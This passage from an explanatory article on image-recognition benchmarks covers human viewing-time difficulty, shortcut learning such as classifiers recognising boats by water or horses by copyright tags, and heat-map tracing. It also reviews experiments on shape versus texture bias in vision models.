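None of these sets shows how hard the photographs are for people. Mayo, Cummings and colleagues at MIT measured this in *How hard are computer vision datasets?* (2023) by varying how long people saw a photograph. They took 2,500 photographs from ImageNet and 2,500 from ObjectNet, covering 50 kinds of household object, and cropped each one around the object. A photograph appeared on a screen for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds, or for 10 seconds. A patterned image then replaced it to interrupt further processing, and the viewer chose one of 50 names.

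A photograph's minimum viewing time is the shortest tested duration at which more than half of the viewers named the object correctly. After discarding some faulty items, the researchers had 200,382 answers for 4,771 photographs.

Most of the photographs were easy, and nearly 90% of a model's benchmark performance comes from pictures that people recognise after a brief flash. Mayo and colleagues warn that any quick vote among several workers tends to throw out hard pictures, and ImageNet's photographs were chosen by vote. On the harder pictures, which more often have poor lighting or something in front of the object, most models' accuracy fell steeply while people's held up. People's accuracy held up partly by definition, because a photograph gets a minimum viewing time only once most people have recognised it.

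More surprisingly, people found ObjectNet about as hard as ImageNet, even though models do far worse on it. People need very little extra time to recognise a chair in an odd position. The human result is better evidence of a difference in vision than the models' 40–45% drop alone, because it rules out the possibility that ObjectNet's objects are just hard to recognise. It doesn't cover everything in ObjectNet, though, because cropping removed most of the clutter and unusual surroundings.

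In AIhub's *Image recognition accuracy an unseen challenge confounding todays AI* (2024), Mayo suggests that the gap may exist because brains have circuits or mechanisms that current models lack and that only difficult images bring out. The gap could also exist because models train on collections with few hard photographs.

### Where the scores stand in 2026

Scores on all three sets have risen a great deal. For years, accuracy on them tracked accuracy on ImageNet along a straight line, so a classifier's ImageNet score roughly predicted its scores on the other sets. According to Mayo and colleagues, models trained on very large datasets scored slightly above the line. CLIP and a similar system called LiT, which both learned from images paired with text, departed from the line altogether. CLIP was also the exception among models, which otherwise barely improved on hard photographs. Hendrycks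 and colleagues had found in 2019 that ten times as much training data raised accuracy on ImageNet-A by less than 10%, so the quantity of data alone probably doesn't explain these results.

By 2022 Google researchers had reported accuracy of about 90% on ImageNet-A, 83% on ObjectNet and 81% on ImageNetV2 for CoCa, another model trained on images and text. The ImageNet-A score equals the estimate for the graduate students. But ImageNet-A's photographs came from public websites, so training data collected from much of the web may include some of them.

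Volkov and colleagues provide figures from which a minimum can be calculated for 2026 models. They ran GPT-5.4, an OpenAI vision-language model, and SigLIP2-g, which matches images to text as CLIP does. They counted the photographs on which the two models gave the same answer and calculated the share of those answers that disagreed with the official label.

| Test set | Photographs | Same answer from both models | Both right, as a share of the whole set |
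|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | 6,801 | 60% |
| ObjectNet (ImageNet categories) | 18,574 | 11,916 | 58% |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 3,541 | 40% |

The last column leaves out every photograph that only one model got right, so each model's accuracy must be at least as high as the figure there. These sets contain wrong labels too, which puts perfect scores out of reach. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 433 labels in ImageNet-A, or about 6% of the set, are wrong.

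On ImageNet itself, GPT-5.4 does worse than specialised classifiers. Its top-1 accuracy is 72.5% with the original labels and 77.6% with the corrected ones, while EVA-02, the best classifier in the comparison, scores 91.3% and 91.4%. This gap is weak evidence that GPT-5.4 recognises fewer objects. EVA-02 was trained on ImageNet's labels and has probably learned the dataset's labelling patterns, including some of its mistakes, which would explain why correcting the labels barely raised its score. GPT-5.4 has to fit its answers to category names that, according to Volkov and colleagues, often misdescribe the photographs filed under them.

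Models now have much less trouble with toys and drawings, which GoogLeNet struggled to recognize in 2014 but the person did not. EVA-02 scores 87.3% on photographs of toys and drawings, compared with 91.5% on all photographs with one label. For GPT-5.4, the difference is only about 2 points.

### What a correct label leaves untested

If a classifier labels a photograph of a boat "boat", the benchmark records only that the label is correct. The person who took the photograph could also say that the boat is about to hit the jetty, how many masts it has, what the rope is for, and whether the man in the red jacket is on the deck or the jetty.

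Training gives a classifier little reason to count an object's parts, since a boat with one mast has the same label as a boat with three. Counting can help when two labels differ in the number of parts, as with ImageNet's labels for catamarans, which have two hulls, and trimarans, which have three. But even a classifier that always tells them apart need not be counting hulls, because trimarans may also differ from catamarans in their outline or in where people photograph them. Hendrycks and colleagues found that networks labeled bicycles and even circles as "tricycle", so those networks had evidently not learned to count wheels.

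The ImageNet competition did test one spatial skill. From 2011 it had a separate task in which programs had to name an object and draw a box around it, because the organisers wanted to know whether programs had learned the object itself or its surroundings. For very large things such as boathouses and mosques, the best entries up to 2014 got the name right 96.4% of the time, but both the name and the box only 73.4% of the time. Russakovsky and colleagues suspected that distinctive backgrounds had made the naming easy. Drawing a box still requires much less spatial understanding than reporting that the man is on the jetty and the boat is to his left.

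Knowing what an object is for can help a person name it. In the 2014 comparison, people could identify a quill from a few barely visible feathers near somebody's hand, because they know how a person holds a pen. The network that beat the human figure in 2015 did worst on letter openers, missing 49% of them even with five guesses. Its guesses included "ruler", "spatula" and "ballpoint", which are reasonable for a thin, straight object if its use is ignored. Yet a program could learn to label every letter opener correctly and still have no information about letters. *Beyond Object Recognition* (2022) partly addresses this with a benchmark that labels objects with their attributes and affordances, meaning what someone can do with them.

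A label also doesn't show what is about to happen. A boat is labeled "boat" whether it is tied up or about to hit the jetty. In Tempe, the car's software would have done better if it had mislabeled the woman but tracked her movement well.

A classifier may still represent information that its labels leave out. A network that outputs only "boat" may have internal values that vary with the number of masts, but its ImageNet score would be the same whether or not it did. Vision-language models make this easier to study because researchers can ask them how many masts there are, and newer tests have them count shapes and trace lines.

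## Background cues: recognising a boat by the water

A classifier can get full marks for "boat" on a benchmark by responding only to the water underneath, which isn't part of the boat but gives the right answer on the training images. This is an example of a shortcut, which Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions, such as real-world use. They argue that shortcuts cause many seemingly unrelated failures of neural networks.

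### A rule that uses only water

Suppose a classifier is trained to tell boats from trees using 100 photographs of each, and water is visible in 95 of the boat photographs and 5 of the tree photographs. If it labelled every photograph with water "boat" and every other photograph "tree", it would be right 95% of the time. But it would label a boat on a trailer in a wood "tree", because the photograph shows no water.

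Testing a model on new photographs from the same source wouldn't reveal that it relies on water to recognise boats, because boats would appear with water in those photographs too. Its score falls only when that pattern changes.

| Test photographs (100 boats, 100 trees) | Boats with water | Trees with water | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training photographs | 95 | 5 | 95% |
| Water equally common behind both | 50 | 50 | 50% |
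| Boats in yards, trees beside lakes | 5 | 95 | 5% |

The classifier is the same in every row. The water rule failed on only ten of its 200 training photographs, so learning about hulls or masts would have improved its training accuracy only a little.

Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple network to tell drawings of stars from drawings of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned their positions. At least three rules fitted the training pictures: shape, position, and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). A person would pick shape, but nothing in the pictures shows that shape is the intended rule.

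### Tracing an answer back to the pixels

To find out which rule a classifier has learned, researchers can trace its score back to the pixels, or change part of the picture and see whether the answer changes.

Tracing produces a heat map, a copy of the image in which colours mark how much each region contributed to the score. One method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts with the score for a label and works backwards through the network. At each neuron, it divides that neuron's share of the score among the inputs, in proportion to what each one contributed. If a neuron's share is 6, and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1 to its total, they receive 4 and 2. In symbols, input i receives

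R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) × R_j

where R_j is the share belonging to neuron j, z_ij is what input i contributed to that neuron, and the sum over k covers all the neuron's inputs. The method repeats this until it reaches the pixels, whose shares add up to the original score. A share can be negative, which means that the pixel counted against the label.

### The classifier that used water for boats

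Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, applied this method to a classifier that behaved much like the invented water rule. The classifier was trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs covering 20 categories.

The classifier was a Fisher vector classifier, an older, non-neural design that measures patterns of edges in small patches of a greyscale image. It summarises these measurements for the whole image and for seven smaller areas, then computes a weighted sum. The separate summaries make it easy to give the bottom of the picture, where the water usually is, its own weights. On the heat maps, water counted strongly towards "boat", while boats and people often counted against that label because they blocked the view of the water. The classifier labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane".

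The classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag. About a fifth of the benchmark's horse photographs had one in a lower corner, and nobody had noticed in years of research use. When the team edited the tag out of a horse photograph, the classifier no longer found a horse. They then added it to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, and the classifier's answer changed to "horse". Samek and Müller (2019) add in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that the classifier recognised trains by the rails.

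Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic around 1900. Hans got the answers from the questioner's reactions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that he couldn't answer when he couldn't see the person's face. Cutting the copyright tag off a photograph tests an image classifier in the same way, by removing a cue it may be relying on.

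Lapuschkin and colleagues also examined a deep neural network on the same photographs. Its heat maps followed the outlines of the boats, including the wreck on land, and removing the copyright tag made almost no difference. Yet this contrast barely showed in the benchmark scores. On average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks pictures of an object above all other pictures, the older classifier scored 80.5% for horses and the network 81.6%. For boats, they scored 70.9% and 77.2%.

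The network used a different shortcut for aeroplanes, treating strips of plain blue at the edge of a photograph as a sign of one. The researchers had made the photographs square by repeating the pixels at the edge to fill the empty strips, so the strips in photographs of aeroplanes tended to be plain blue. Filling them with random noise instead lowered the network's "aeroplane" scores. The team missed this shortcut when they looked through the network's heat maps by eye, but found it using a program that sorted the maps into groups.

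Deep networks can also learn to rely on the copyright tag, as VGG16 did in an experiment in *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) after training on the PASCAL photographs. Lapuschkin and colleagues credit their own network's resistance partly to earlier training on ImageNet, which is larger and more varied than PASCAL. If they are right, the use of water to recognise boats reflects a small set of photographs and one old design more than machine vision in general.

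### How far to trust a heat map

A heat map shows which part of a photograph a classifier relied on, but not which feature of that part it used. If the lower half is highlighted, the classifier may have used the colour of the water, the pattern of the waves or the straight line of the horizon. The maps for the Fisher vector classifier are also coarse, because the method cannot trace a score to individual pixels within a patch and spreads it evenly over them.

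Different methods can also produce different maps of the same network. Sensitivity analysis measures how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly, not how much the pixel contributed to the score. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared it with relevance propagation on a network that played Breakout, a video game in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall. Relevance propagation highlighted the ball and, later in training, the tunnels that the network had learned to dig through the wall. Sensitivity analysis highlighted the area around the ball but gave the tunnels no weight, so someone using only that map would have missed the network's main strategy.

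The evidence about horses is stronger than the evidence about boats because the researchers added and removed the copyright tag and saw the answer change, whereas the claim that boats are recognised by the water rests mostly on heat maps, with the shipwreck as the only supporting test.

Comparing scores without a heat map can also mislead. Both of Lapuschkin's classifiers did better on horse photographs that contained show-jumping hurdles, but according to the heat maps, only the older one used the hurdles. The newer one, a network, was responding to the horses and riders, which were photographed from the front in mid-jump.

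### Familiar objects in unfamiliar places

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) describes a commercial image-labelling service that labelled a cow in a pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. For cows on a beach, its top five labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore", but not "cow".

"Recognition in Terra Incognita" measured the problem using 57,868 photographs from camera traps at 20 places in the American Southwest. Camera traps stay in one place and take a photograph when an animal's heat or movement triggers them. The researchers trained a classifier on photographs from ten of these places, then tested it on photographs taken on other days at the same ten and on photographs from nine places it had never encountered.

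| | Error at familiar places | Error at new places |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Photograph cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

The mix of species probably doesn't explain the difference, since it was similar at both sets of places. The background can't explain all of it. Cropping the images removes most of the background and cuts the gap from about 22 percentage points to 11, but the error rate still more than doubles at new places. Lighting, camera type and viewing angle also differ between places. In one mistake, the classifier called a bobcat in an unfamiliar pose a raccoon.

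Training on four times as many photographs from the same places raised accuracy on cropped pictures from new places only from 80.6% to 83.4%. The researchers didn't test people, and some of the pictures are so dark or blurred that biologists had to check neighbouring frames to identify the animal. The study is therefore good evidence that a change of place lowers a classifier's accuracy, but it can't show how much less it would lower a person's. The problem remains, and *WildIng* (2026) uses these photographs, along with others from the Serengeti, to test a model designed to cope with a change of region.

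Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, cut an elephant out of one photograph, pasted it into a photograph of a living room and moved it around. An object detector, a program that draws a box around each object and labels it, missed the elephant in many positions and in one position labelled it a chair. It also stopped detecting a cup and a book, and changed a chair's label to "couch".

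The researchers repeated this with 29 images and compared the detector's boxes before and after, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The match fell below 0.5 at about 21% of the positions, much of it because the pasted object covered other things. When they counted only positions where it didn't cover any other objects, the figure was 4.5%. That is small but hard to excuse, since the rest of the room looked exactly as before.

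Rosenfeld and colleagues pasted an elephant into a photograph of a living room, and they list the hard edges of the cut-out among the possible causes of the errors that followed. Copying an object to another spot in its own photograph also caused errors, so a strange combination of objects can't be the only reason. The researchers tested the effect of surroundings more clearly with a different detector, which had labelled a partly hidden cat "zebra". When they blanked out everything except the cat, the label became "cat". When they put random noise around the cat instead, the label became "dog".

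### Confidence in scraps of an image

A cue doesn't have to be something a person could name, like water or rails. In the MIT-led study *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020), Carter, Jain and colleagues removed pixels from photographs step by step, each time choosing those the network needed least, until 5% were left. On CIFAR-10, a small benchmark with ten categories, that is about 50 scattered pixels per image.

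A network called ResNet18, trained on whole photographs, correctly labelled 95.2% of whole photographs and 94.8% of the scraps. Its confidence was slightly higher on the scraps. Four people tried 100 of the scraps and got 19.2% right on average, when guessing would give 10%.

One study looked for small sets of pixels in ImageNet photographs that were enough to keep a network at least 90% confident in its label. The pixels for "pizza" were mostly on the plate's edge and the table. Those for "giant panda" included bamboo, and those for "traffic light" were in the sky.

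The comparison with people favours the network, because the procedure kept whichever pixels suited that particular network. A second ResNet18, trained the same way from a different random start, classified only 25.8% of the first one's pixel subsets correctly, which is not much better than people did. The subsets also show which pixels are enough for the network to give an answer, but it may use different ones when it has the whole picture.

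Carter and colleagues answer part of this objection by training new networks only on scraps. These networks reached about 95% accuracy on scraps of new photographs, which the researchers take as proof that the dots contain real patterns in the benchmark. Some of the information may come from the selection itself, since the first network's answer determined which dots stayed. The researchers also conclude that if a network depends on meaningless dots, an accurate heat map will look like nonsense, and a method designed to produce sensible-looking maps will hide the fault.

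Two changes reduced the problem without removing it. Averaging the answers of several networks increased how much of the picture was needed for a confident answer, and so did deleting a random fifth of the pixels during training and testing. Deleting pixels lowered ResNet18's accuracy on ordinary photographs by one percentage point, to 94.2%, but raised it from 75.1% to 80.4% on photographs with blur, noise and other damage.

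### Large models trained without labels

Many newer models, including CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, learn from huge collections of images that nobody has sorted into categories. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn by matching two altered crops of the same picture. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) found that such models still rely on shortcuts, despite the variety of their training images.

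Their heat maps suggested that CLIP treated two pictures of garbage trucks as similar partly because both had writing in the corner. In pictures of fish, all three models responded to the people holding the fish and hardly at all to the fish themselves. To test both findings, the team trained a simple classifier on each model's representations, added a logo to every truck picture, and separately kept only the fish pictures with people in them.

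| Accuracy (%) | Trucks | Trucks, all with a logo | Fish | Fish, all with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Network trained with labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

Most of these drops are modest, much smaller than the collapse of the water rule, but they follow from how each model learned. CLIP learns to use writing in a picture because it helps match the picture with its caption. A person in the middle of a photograph tends to appear in both crops, so a model can match the crops without any information about the fish. Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that the training method matters more here than the photographs, so adding photographs may not help.

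The same weakness can do more harm in medicine. A version of CLIP adapted to medical images scored 88.6% in detecting COVID-19 from chest X-rays, but it relied on text printed on the scans. In the more varied of the two X-ray collections, it wrongly flagged 40% of the patients who didn't have the disease.

The researchers easily fixed CLIP's problem with logos by removing the internal features that responded most to text. Accuracy on the trucks with logos returned to 85.0%.

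The models in the table date from 2020 and 2021 and are small by the standards of 2026, so the figures don't apply to current chat assistants. CoCa's high score on ObjectNet, which controls for background, is some evidence that later models depend less on an object's usual surroundings. But chat assistants may take another shortcut by answering from what they have learned about an object instead of from the picture.

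### People use context too

People also rely on surroundings. Geirhos and colleagues agree that people recognise an object faster in its expected setting, but say that people's answers suffer much less than a model's when the setting is missing. Rosenfeld and colleagues also note that people can recognise objects out of context, though more slowly. People probably did better than chance on Carter's image scraps because a few blue dots suggest an aeroplane, a ship or a bird. Guessing this way is close to the water rule, and it was sensible with so little of the image visible.

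Animals learn shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by telling apart very similar colours, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. The rats were actually using the smell of the paint. So learning a shortcut does not in itself distinguish a machine from an animal.

Whether a background cue is useful context or a shortcut depends partly on how much weight it is given. In the invented training set, water is 95 / 5 = 19 times as common in boat photographs as in tree photographs. Seeing water should therefore multiply the odds of "boat" by 19, and seeing none should divide them by 19. This assumes that boats and trees are equally common and that water and shape are independent clues. If a clear view of a hull and mast favours "boat" by 10,000 to 1, the odds for a boat in a wood are still 10,000 / 19, or about 526 to 1. In thick fog,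 the shape might favour "boat" by only 2 to 1. With no water in view, the odds then fall to 2 / 19, and "tree" becomes the better answer.

It also matters whether the cue works elsewhere. Boats float, so water is a good clue almost anywhere, while the copyright tag appeared with horses only because of where the photographs came from. Geirhos and colleagues describe a case in between, a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays partly by recognising the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and using how common the disease was there. Each hospital's disease rate was real information about its patients, but it did not help at new hospitals.

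A program that calls a boat in fog a tree may therefore be weighing the evidence much as a person would. If it also calls a clearly visible boat on a trailer a tree, it is giving the background too much weight or the boat too little. Human vision doesn't work this way, but the difference may come from what the program learned from its photographs, as the network that recognised the shipwreck on land suggests.

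## Shape and texture experiments

The heat maps of the network that recognised a shipwreck on land followed the outlines of boats, but they can't show whether the network was responding to the boats' shape or to their planks, paint and rope. Researchers call surface patterns like these texture, which looks much the same across a surface. A classifier could learn to label planks "boat" and wrinkled grey skin "elephant" without learning anything about the shape of hulls or trunks.

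People recognise objects mostly by shape. They can identify an elephant made of glass or drawn in outline, even though neither has the texture of elephant skin. Researchers can therefore test how human-like a classifier is by showing it images of objects with the right shape but the wrong texture.

### Glass figurines and scrambled camels

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, ran five experiments of this kind on AlexNet and VGG-19, two networks trained on ImageNet and now more than a decade old. Both are convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which slide small pattern detectors across the image. Each value in an early layer depends on a small area of the image, and each value in a later layer depends on a larger area.

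The first experiment used 40 silhouettes, half of them animals and half manufactured objects, each filled with the surface of something else, such as a teapot with the dimples of a golf ball or a camel with zebra stripes. VGG-19's first choice matched the shape for 5 of the 40, the texture for 4, and neither for the other 31. Its top three guesses for an aeroplane filled with otter fur were "hatchet", "nail" and "hook", in that order. The correct label for the shape was among the top five guesses for 7 of the 20 manufactured objects but only 1 of the 20 animals.

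The researchers next tested both networks on photographs of 20 real glass figurines. Neither network's top guess was right for any of them. VGG-19 labeled a goose a "web site" and a polar bear a "can opener". It did include "grand piano" among its top five guesses for a glass piano, so the researchers tested it on five more glass pianos, and it missed all five.

The networks did no better with 40 outline drawings, and none of their first choices were correct. VGG-19's first or second choice was "envelope" for 14 of the drawings, probably because an envelope is also a white area with thin black lines.

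VGG-19 did much better on solid black silhouettes. Its top five guesses included the right label for 20 of 40, which it could hardly have managed without some information about shape. But colour still mattered, as the number fell to 7 for white silhouettes on black and to 9 for red ones on white. VGG-19 recognised a black cannon, but its guesses for a red one included "fire engine".

The last experiment tested what kind of shape information VGG-19 had. The researchers made two altered versions of six silhouettes that the network had recognised. In one, they rearranged the parts, which spoils the overall shape but leaves most of the small curves and corners. In the other, they made the edges jagged, which keeps the overall shape but spoils those small features. Ten people saw each version, with each picture shown for one second.

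| Silhouettes | VGG-19, right label in top five | People |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 6 of 6 | 97% (on other objects) |
| Parts rearranged | 5 of 6 | 28% |
| Jagged edges | 0 of 6 | 92% |

This reversal is striking, but it comes from six pictures. The 28% is hardly a human failure either, since the scrambled parts of a camel no longer form a camel, as the participants remarked. VGG-19 often labelled the jagged-edged pictures as curly-haired dogs such as poodles, so the jagged edges may have added a misleading cue as well as removing a useful one. The arrangement of parts also made some difference to the network, whose average probability for the right label was 2.26 times as high before scrambling as after.

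Baker and colleagues conclude that convolutional neural networks (CNNs) have information about local shape, such as the curve of a hammer's claw, but none about how the parts fit together. They suspected that CNNs could not classify objects by overall shape alone, even after training designed to teach it.

### Cats with elephant skin

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) introduced the test that most later work uses. The test relies on cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one kind of object with the texture of another.

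1. They collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, from 16 categories that include boats, cats, chairs and elephants. They also collected 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin or rows of bottles.
2. They kept only pictures that all four of their networks recognised. A wrong answer later on could then not come from an object or texture that a network didn't know.
3. They combined the pictures by style transfer. This technique adjusts an image's pixels until the image keeps the layout of one picture but takes on the surface patterns of another. The result was 1,280 images, 80 of which had matching shape and texture and did not count.
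4. Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then had a second and a half to click on one of 16 icons. The networks answered the same images.

ResNet-50, given a cat with elephant skin, put 64% on "Indian elephant". No cat appeared among its top three answers.

The researchers summarise each set of answers as a shape bias:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

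Answers that follow neither cue don't enter the formula. In the invented examples below, three models each answer 1,000 cue-conflict images.

| | Shape | Texture | Neither | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 150 | 450 | 400 | 150 / 600 = 25% |
| Model B | 30 | 90 | 880 | 30 / 120 = 25% |
| Model C | 150 | 50 | 800 | 150 / 200 = 75% |

The shape-bias measure excludes 40% of model A's answers. Model B has the same shape bias as model A but recognises hardly anything. Model C looks far more human than model A only because it names fewer textures; both name the same number of shapes correctly.

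People's shape bias was 96%. A separate group, told to ignore shapes and click on the texture, still mostly answered by shape. ResNet-50's shape bias was 22%, and the other three networks scored between 17% and 43%.

The measured size of the texture bias depends partly on how the images are made. Applying the same formula to Baker's re-textured silhouettes gives VGG-19 a shape bias of 56% (5 of 9 answers), though nine answers are very few and 31 others were excluded. Its close relative VGG-16 scored 17% on the cue-conflict images. Geirhos and colleagues also tried textures cut to the outline of an object. The networks showed a weaker texture bias on these than on style-transfer images, and people still preferred shape.

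### Training on repainted photographs

Texture alone may be enough to classify ImageNet photographs, which could explain why networks learn it. Geirhos and colleagues tested BagNet, a version of ResNet-50 that can only combine evidence from separate small squares of the picture and has no information about how the squares are arranged. With squares of 9 by 9 pixels, it had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet photographs.

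The researchers then removed texture as a useful cue by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that a lemur might have the brushwork of a seascape. They called the result Stylized-ImageNet. After training on these pictures, an ordinary ResNet-50 reached 79% accuracy on them, while the BagNet with the smallest squares reached only 10%.

When trained on style-transferred images, ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 81% on the cue-conflict images, up from 22%. Its design was unchanged, and the training images were made with a different style transfer method from the test images. This is strong evidence that the 22% came from training and not from the network's design.

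The benefits of shape bias are less clear. The retrained network was much better at recognizing images with several kinds of visual noise, approaching human performance, but its top-1 accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.1% to 60.2%. On a benchmark of 15 other kinds of damage, including fog, blur and compression, it did no better on average than the standard network. A network trained on both ordinary and repainted photographs did clearly better on that benchmark and lost only about 1.5 points of accuracy on ordinary photographs. So the gain may come from more varied training pictures, with shape bias as a side effect.

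*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) supports this doubt. Among the ImageNet models it compares, the higher a model's shape bias, the lower its accuracy on ordinary photographs. Shape bias did not explain accuracy on damaged photographs. ImageNet photographs have real textures, so a model that ignores texture loses useful information.

### How the score reached the human range

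Later models closed most of the gap with humans in shape bias. Some are vision transformers, in which each layer can update the values for one image patch using those of every other patch. ViT-22B, a very large vision transformer, held the record for shape bias until *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) tested three image generators.

Researchers can turn a text-to-image generator into a classifier by checking which description best accounts for a given picture. Imagen's shape bias was 99%, Stable Diffusion's 93% and Parti's 92%, all within the 92% to 99% range of individual people. ViT-22B scored lower than all three, although it is larger and had more training data.

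Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, brought an ordinary ResNet-50 most of the way to human-like reliance on shape by copying how human sight develops. Newborns see blurred, washed-out, low-contrast images. The researchers combined decades of measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 into a schedule for degrading the training pictures. Each pass through the training set represented about two months of life, and the pictures gradually became sharper, more colourful and richer in faint detail.

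On a collection of 1.5 million images, normal training gave a shape bias of 34%. The strongest version of the infant schedule raised it to 90%, which matches the figure for four-year-olds. A milder version reached 83% but lowered accuracy by 4.3 points. The mildest reached 70% and raised accuracy from 63% to 65%, so a higher shape bias doesn't always lower accuracy.

Blur mattered less than contrast. Copying only the development of sharpness gave a shape bias of 41%, while copying only the development of contrast gave 73%. The researchers suggest that strong contrasts mostly mark an object's overall structure and faint ones its texture, so a network that starts without the faint ones has to learn structure first. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) tried a related schedule on videos, adding the slow, continuous change that infants see, and also reports better performance on damaged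 images.

| Answers from | Shape bias | Points above or below adults |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 96% | |
| Imagen | 99% | +3 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | −3 |
| Parti | 92% | −4 |
| ResNet-50, infant schedule | 90% | −6 |
| ResNet-50, repainted photographs | 81% | −15 |
| AlexNet | 43% | −53 |
| GoogLeNet | 31% | −65 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary ImageNet | 22% | −74 |
| VGG-16 | 17% | −79 |

Lu and colleagues' model relied on shape more than every other model in their comparison, including several vision-language models. They describe this as the strongest reliance on shape reported so far, but they overlook Imagen's 99%.

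This table shows that the 22% score doesn't prove machines can't see shape. But a score in the human range may reflect how shape use is measured rather than better shape recognition, since model C scored 75% without naming any more shapes than model A.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the cue-conflict test was unfair. In their example, a boat with the texture of chairs, the "texture" includes recognisable bits of chair, so an answer of "chair" may be based on shape. Style transfer also spreads the texture over the background, so it covers a larger area than the object. The people in the original experiment answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

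A model's choice between two conflicting cues also doesn't show how much it relies on either one, since it may still classify images accurately without the cue it chose. Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They weakened texture by smoothing away fine surface detail. They disrupted shape by cutting each picture into a grid and shuffling the squares. A 3-by-3 grid disrupted overall shape, and a 6-by-6 grid disrupted local shape as well. Twenty people took the same test, choosing from written names instead of icons.

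A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy when texture was weakened and 83% when the image was cut into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled. With a 6-by-6 grid, it kept 28%, while people kept 76%. The same network with a modern training recipe kept 62%, and ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN, kept 65%.

The comparison between shape and texture is less reliable than the comparison between people and networks, because the experiment removed more of the shape than of the texture. The researchers' measurements show that this kind of smoothing leaves about half of the original texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle leaves less than a fifth of the shape. A network that keeps 80% of its accuracy with half the texture gone might keep much less with nearly all of it gone. People and networks saw the same pictures, however, so comparing 76% with 28% is fair.

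The results also fit Baker's fairly well. In both, a standard CNN can still recognize an object when its large parts change places but fails when small pieces of its contour are disrupted. The disagreement is partly about whether to call those small pieces texture or local shape. Either way, the old networks made little use of the whole object.

### Two animals from the same sixteen pieces

In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues devised a test that models can't solve by relying on texture. They used an image generator to produce 16 square pieces that form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. The two pictures differ only in where the pieces go.

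The test has 72 such pairs, drawn from nine kinds of animal. A model scores only if it names both animals in a pair correctly, so a model that called everything with those pieces a wolf would get one picture right but score nothing. Random guessing would succeed with 1 pair in 81. The researchers tested 86 models, and people took the same test with each picture on screen for three-quarters of a second.

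| Model | Pairs correct, out of 72 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, a vision transformer trained on images with text | 56 | 78% |
| DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels | 44 | 61% |
| Vision transformer trained on labels | 17 | 24% |
| ResNet-50 | 12 | 17% |
| BagNets | 1 to 4 | 1% to 6% |

The best models came close to the human score. The BagNets serve as a check on whether a model could score well using only the new patterns that form where two pieces meet. BagNets can use these patterns but not the overall arrangement, and they scored near chance.

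Training on repainted photographs greatly raised shape bias but barely changed the whole-object score. The same was true of two other methods known to raise shape bias. Across all the models, the two measures correlated only moderately, at 0.64, so shape bias accounts for about 41% of the variation in whole-object scores. Much of what ResNet-50 learned from the repainted photographs was evidently to ignore texture, which makes it more like model C than like a person.

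(For the shape-bias side of this comparison, Doshi and colleagues used a corrected formula, which multiplies the usual figure by the share of all images answered by shape and takes the square root. Models A and B both have a shape bias of 25%, but the corrected figures are 19% and 9%.)

They also repeated the cue-conflict test after removing the texture from the background. Ordinary networks improved about as much as they would have if retrained on repainted photographs, which supports Burgert's complaint about backgrounds.

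To find out how DINOv2 combines the pieces, the researchers restricted which patches could influence each other in a middle layer. The whole-object score dropped sharply when each patch could draw only on patches within one or two steps, but hardly changed when it could draw only on patches further away. So the model depends on comparing distant parts of the picture, which is roughly what recognising an object by its shape requires. The animals all have the same painted black texture, though, and the test can't show whether a model treats everyday photographs the same way.

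### Texture in brains

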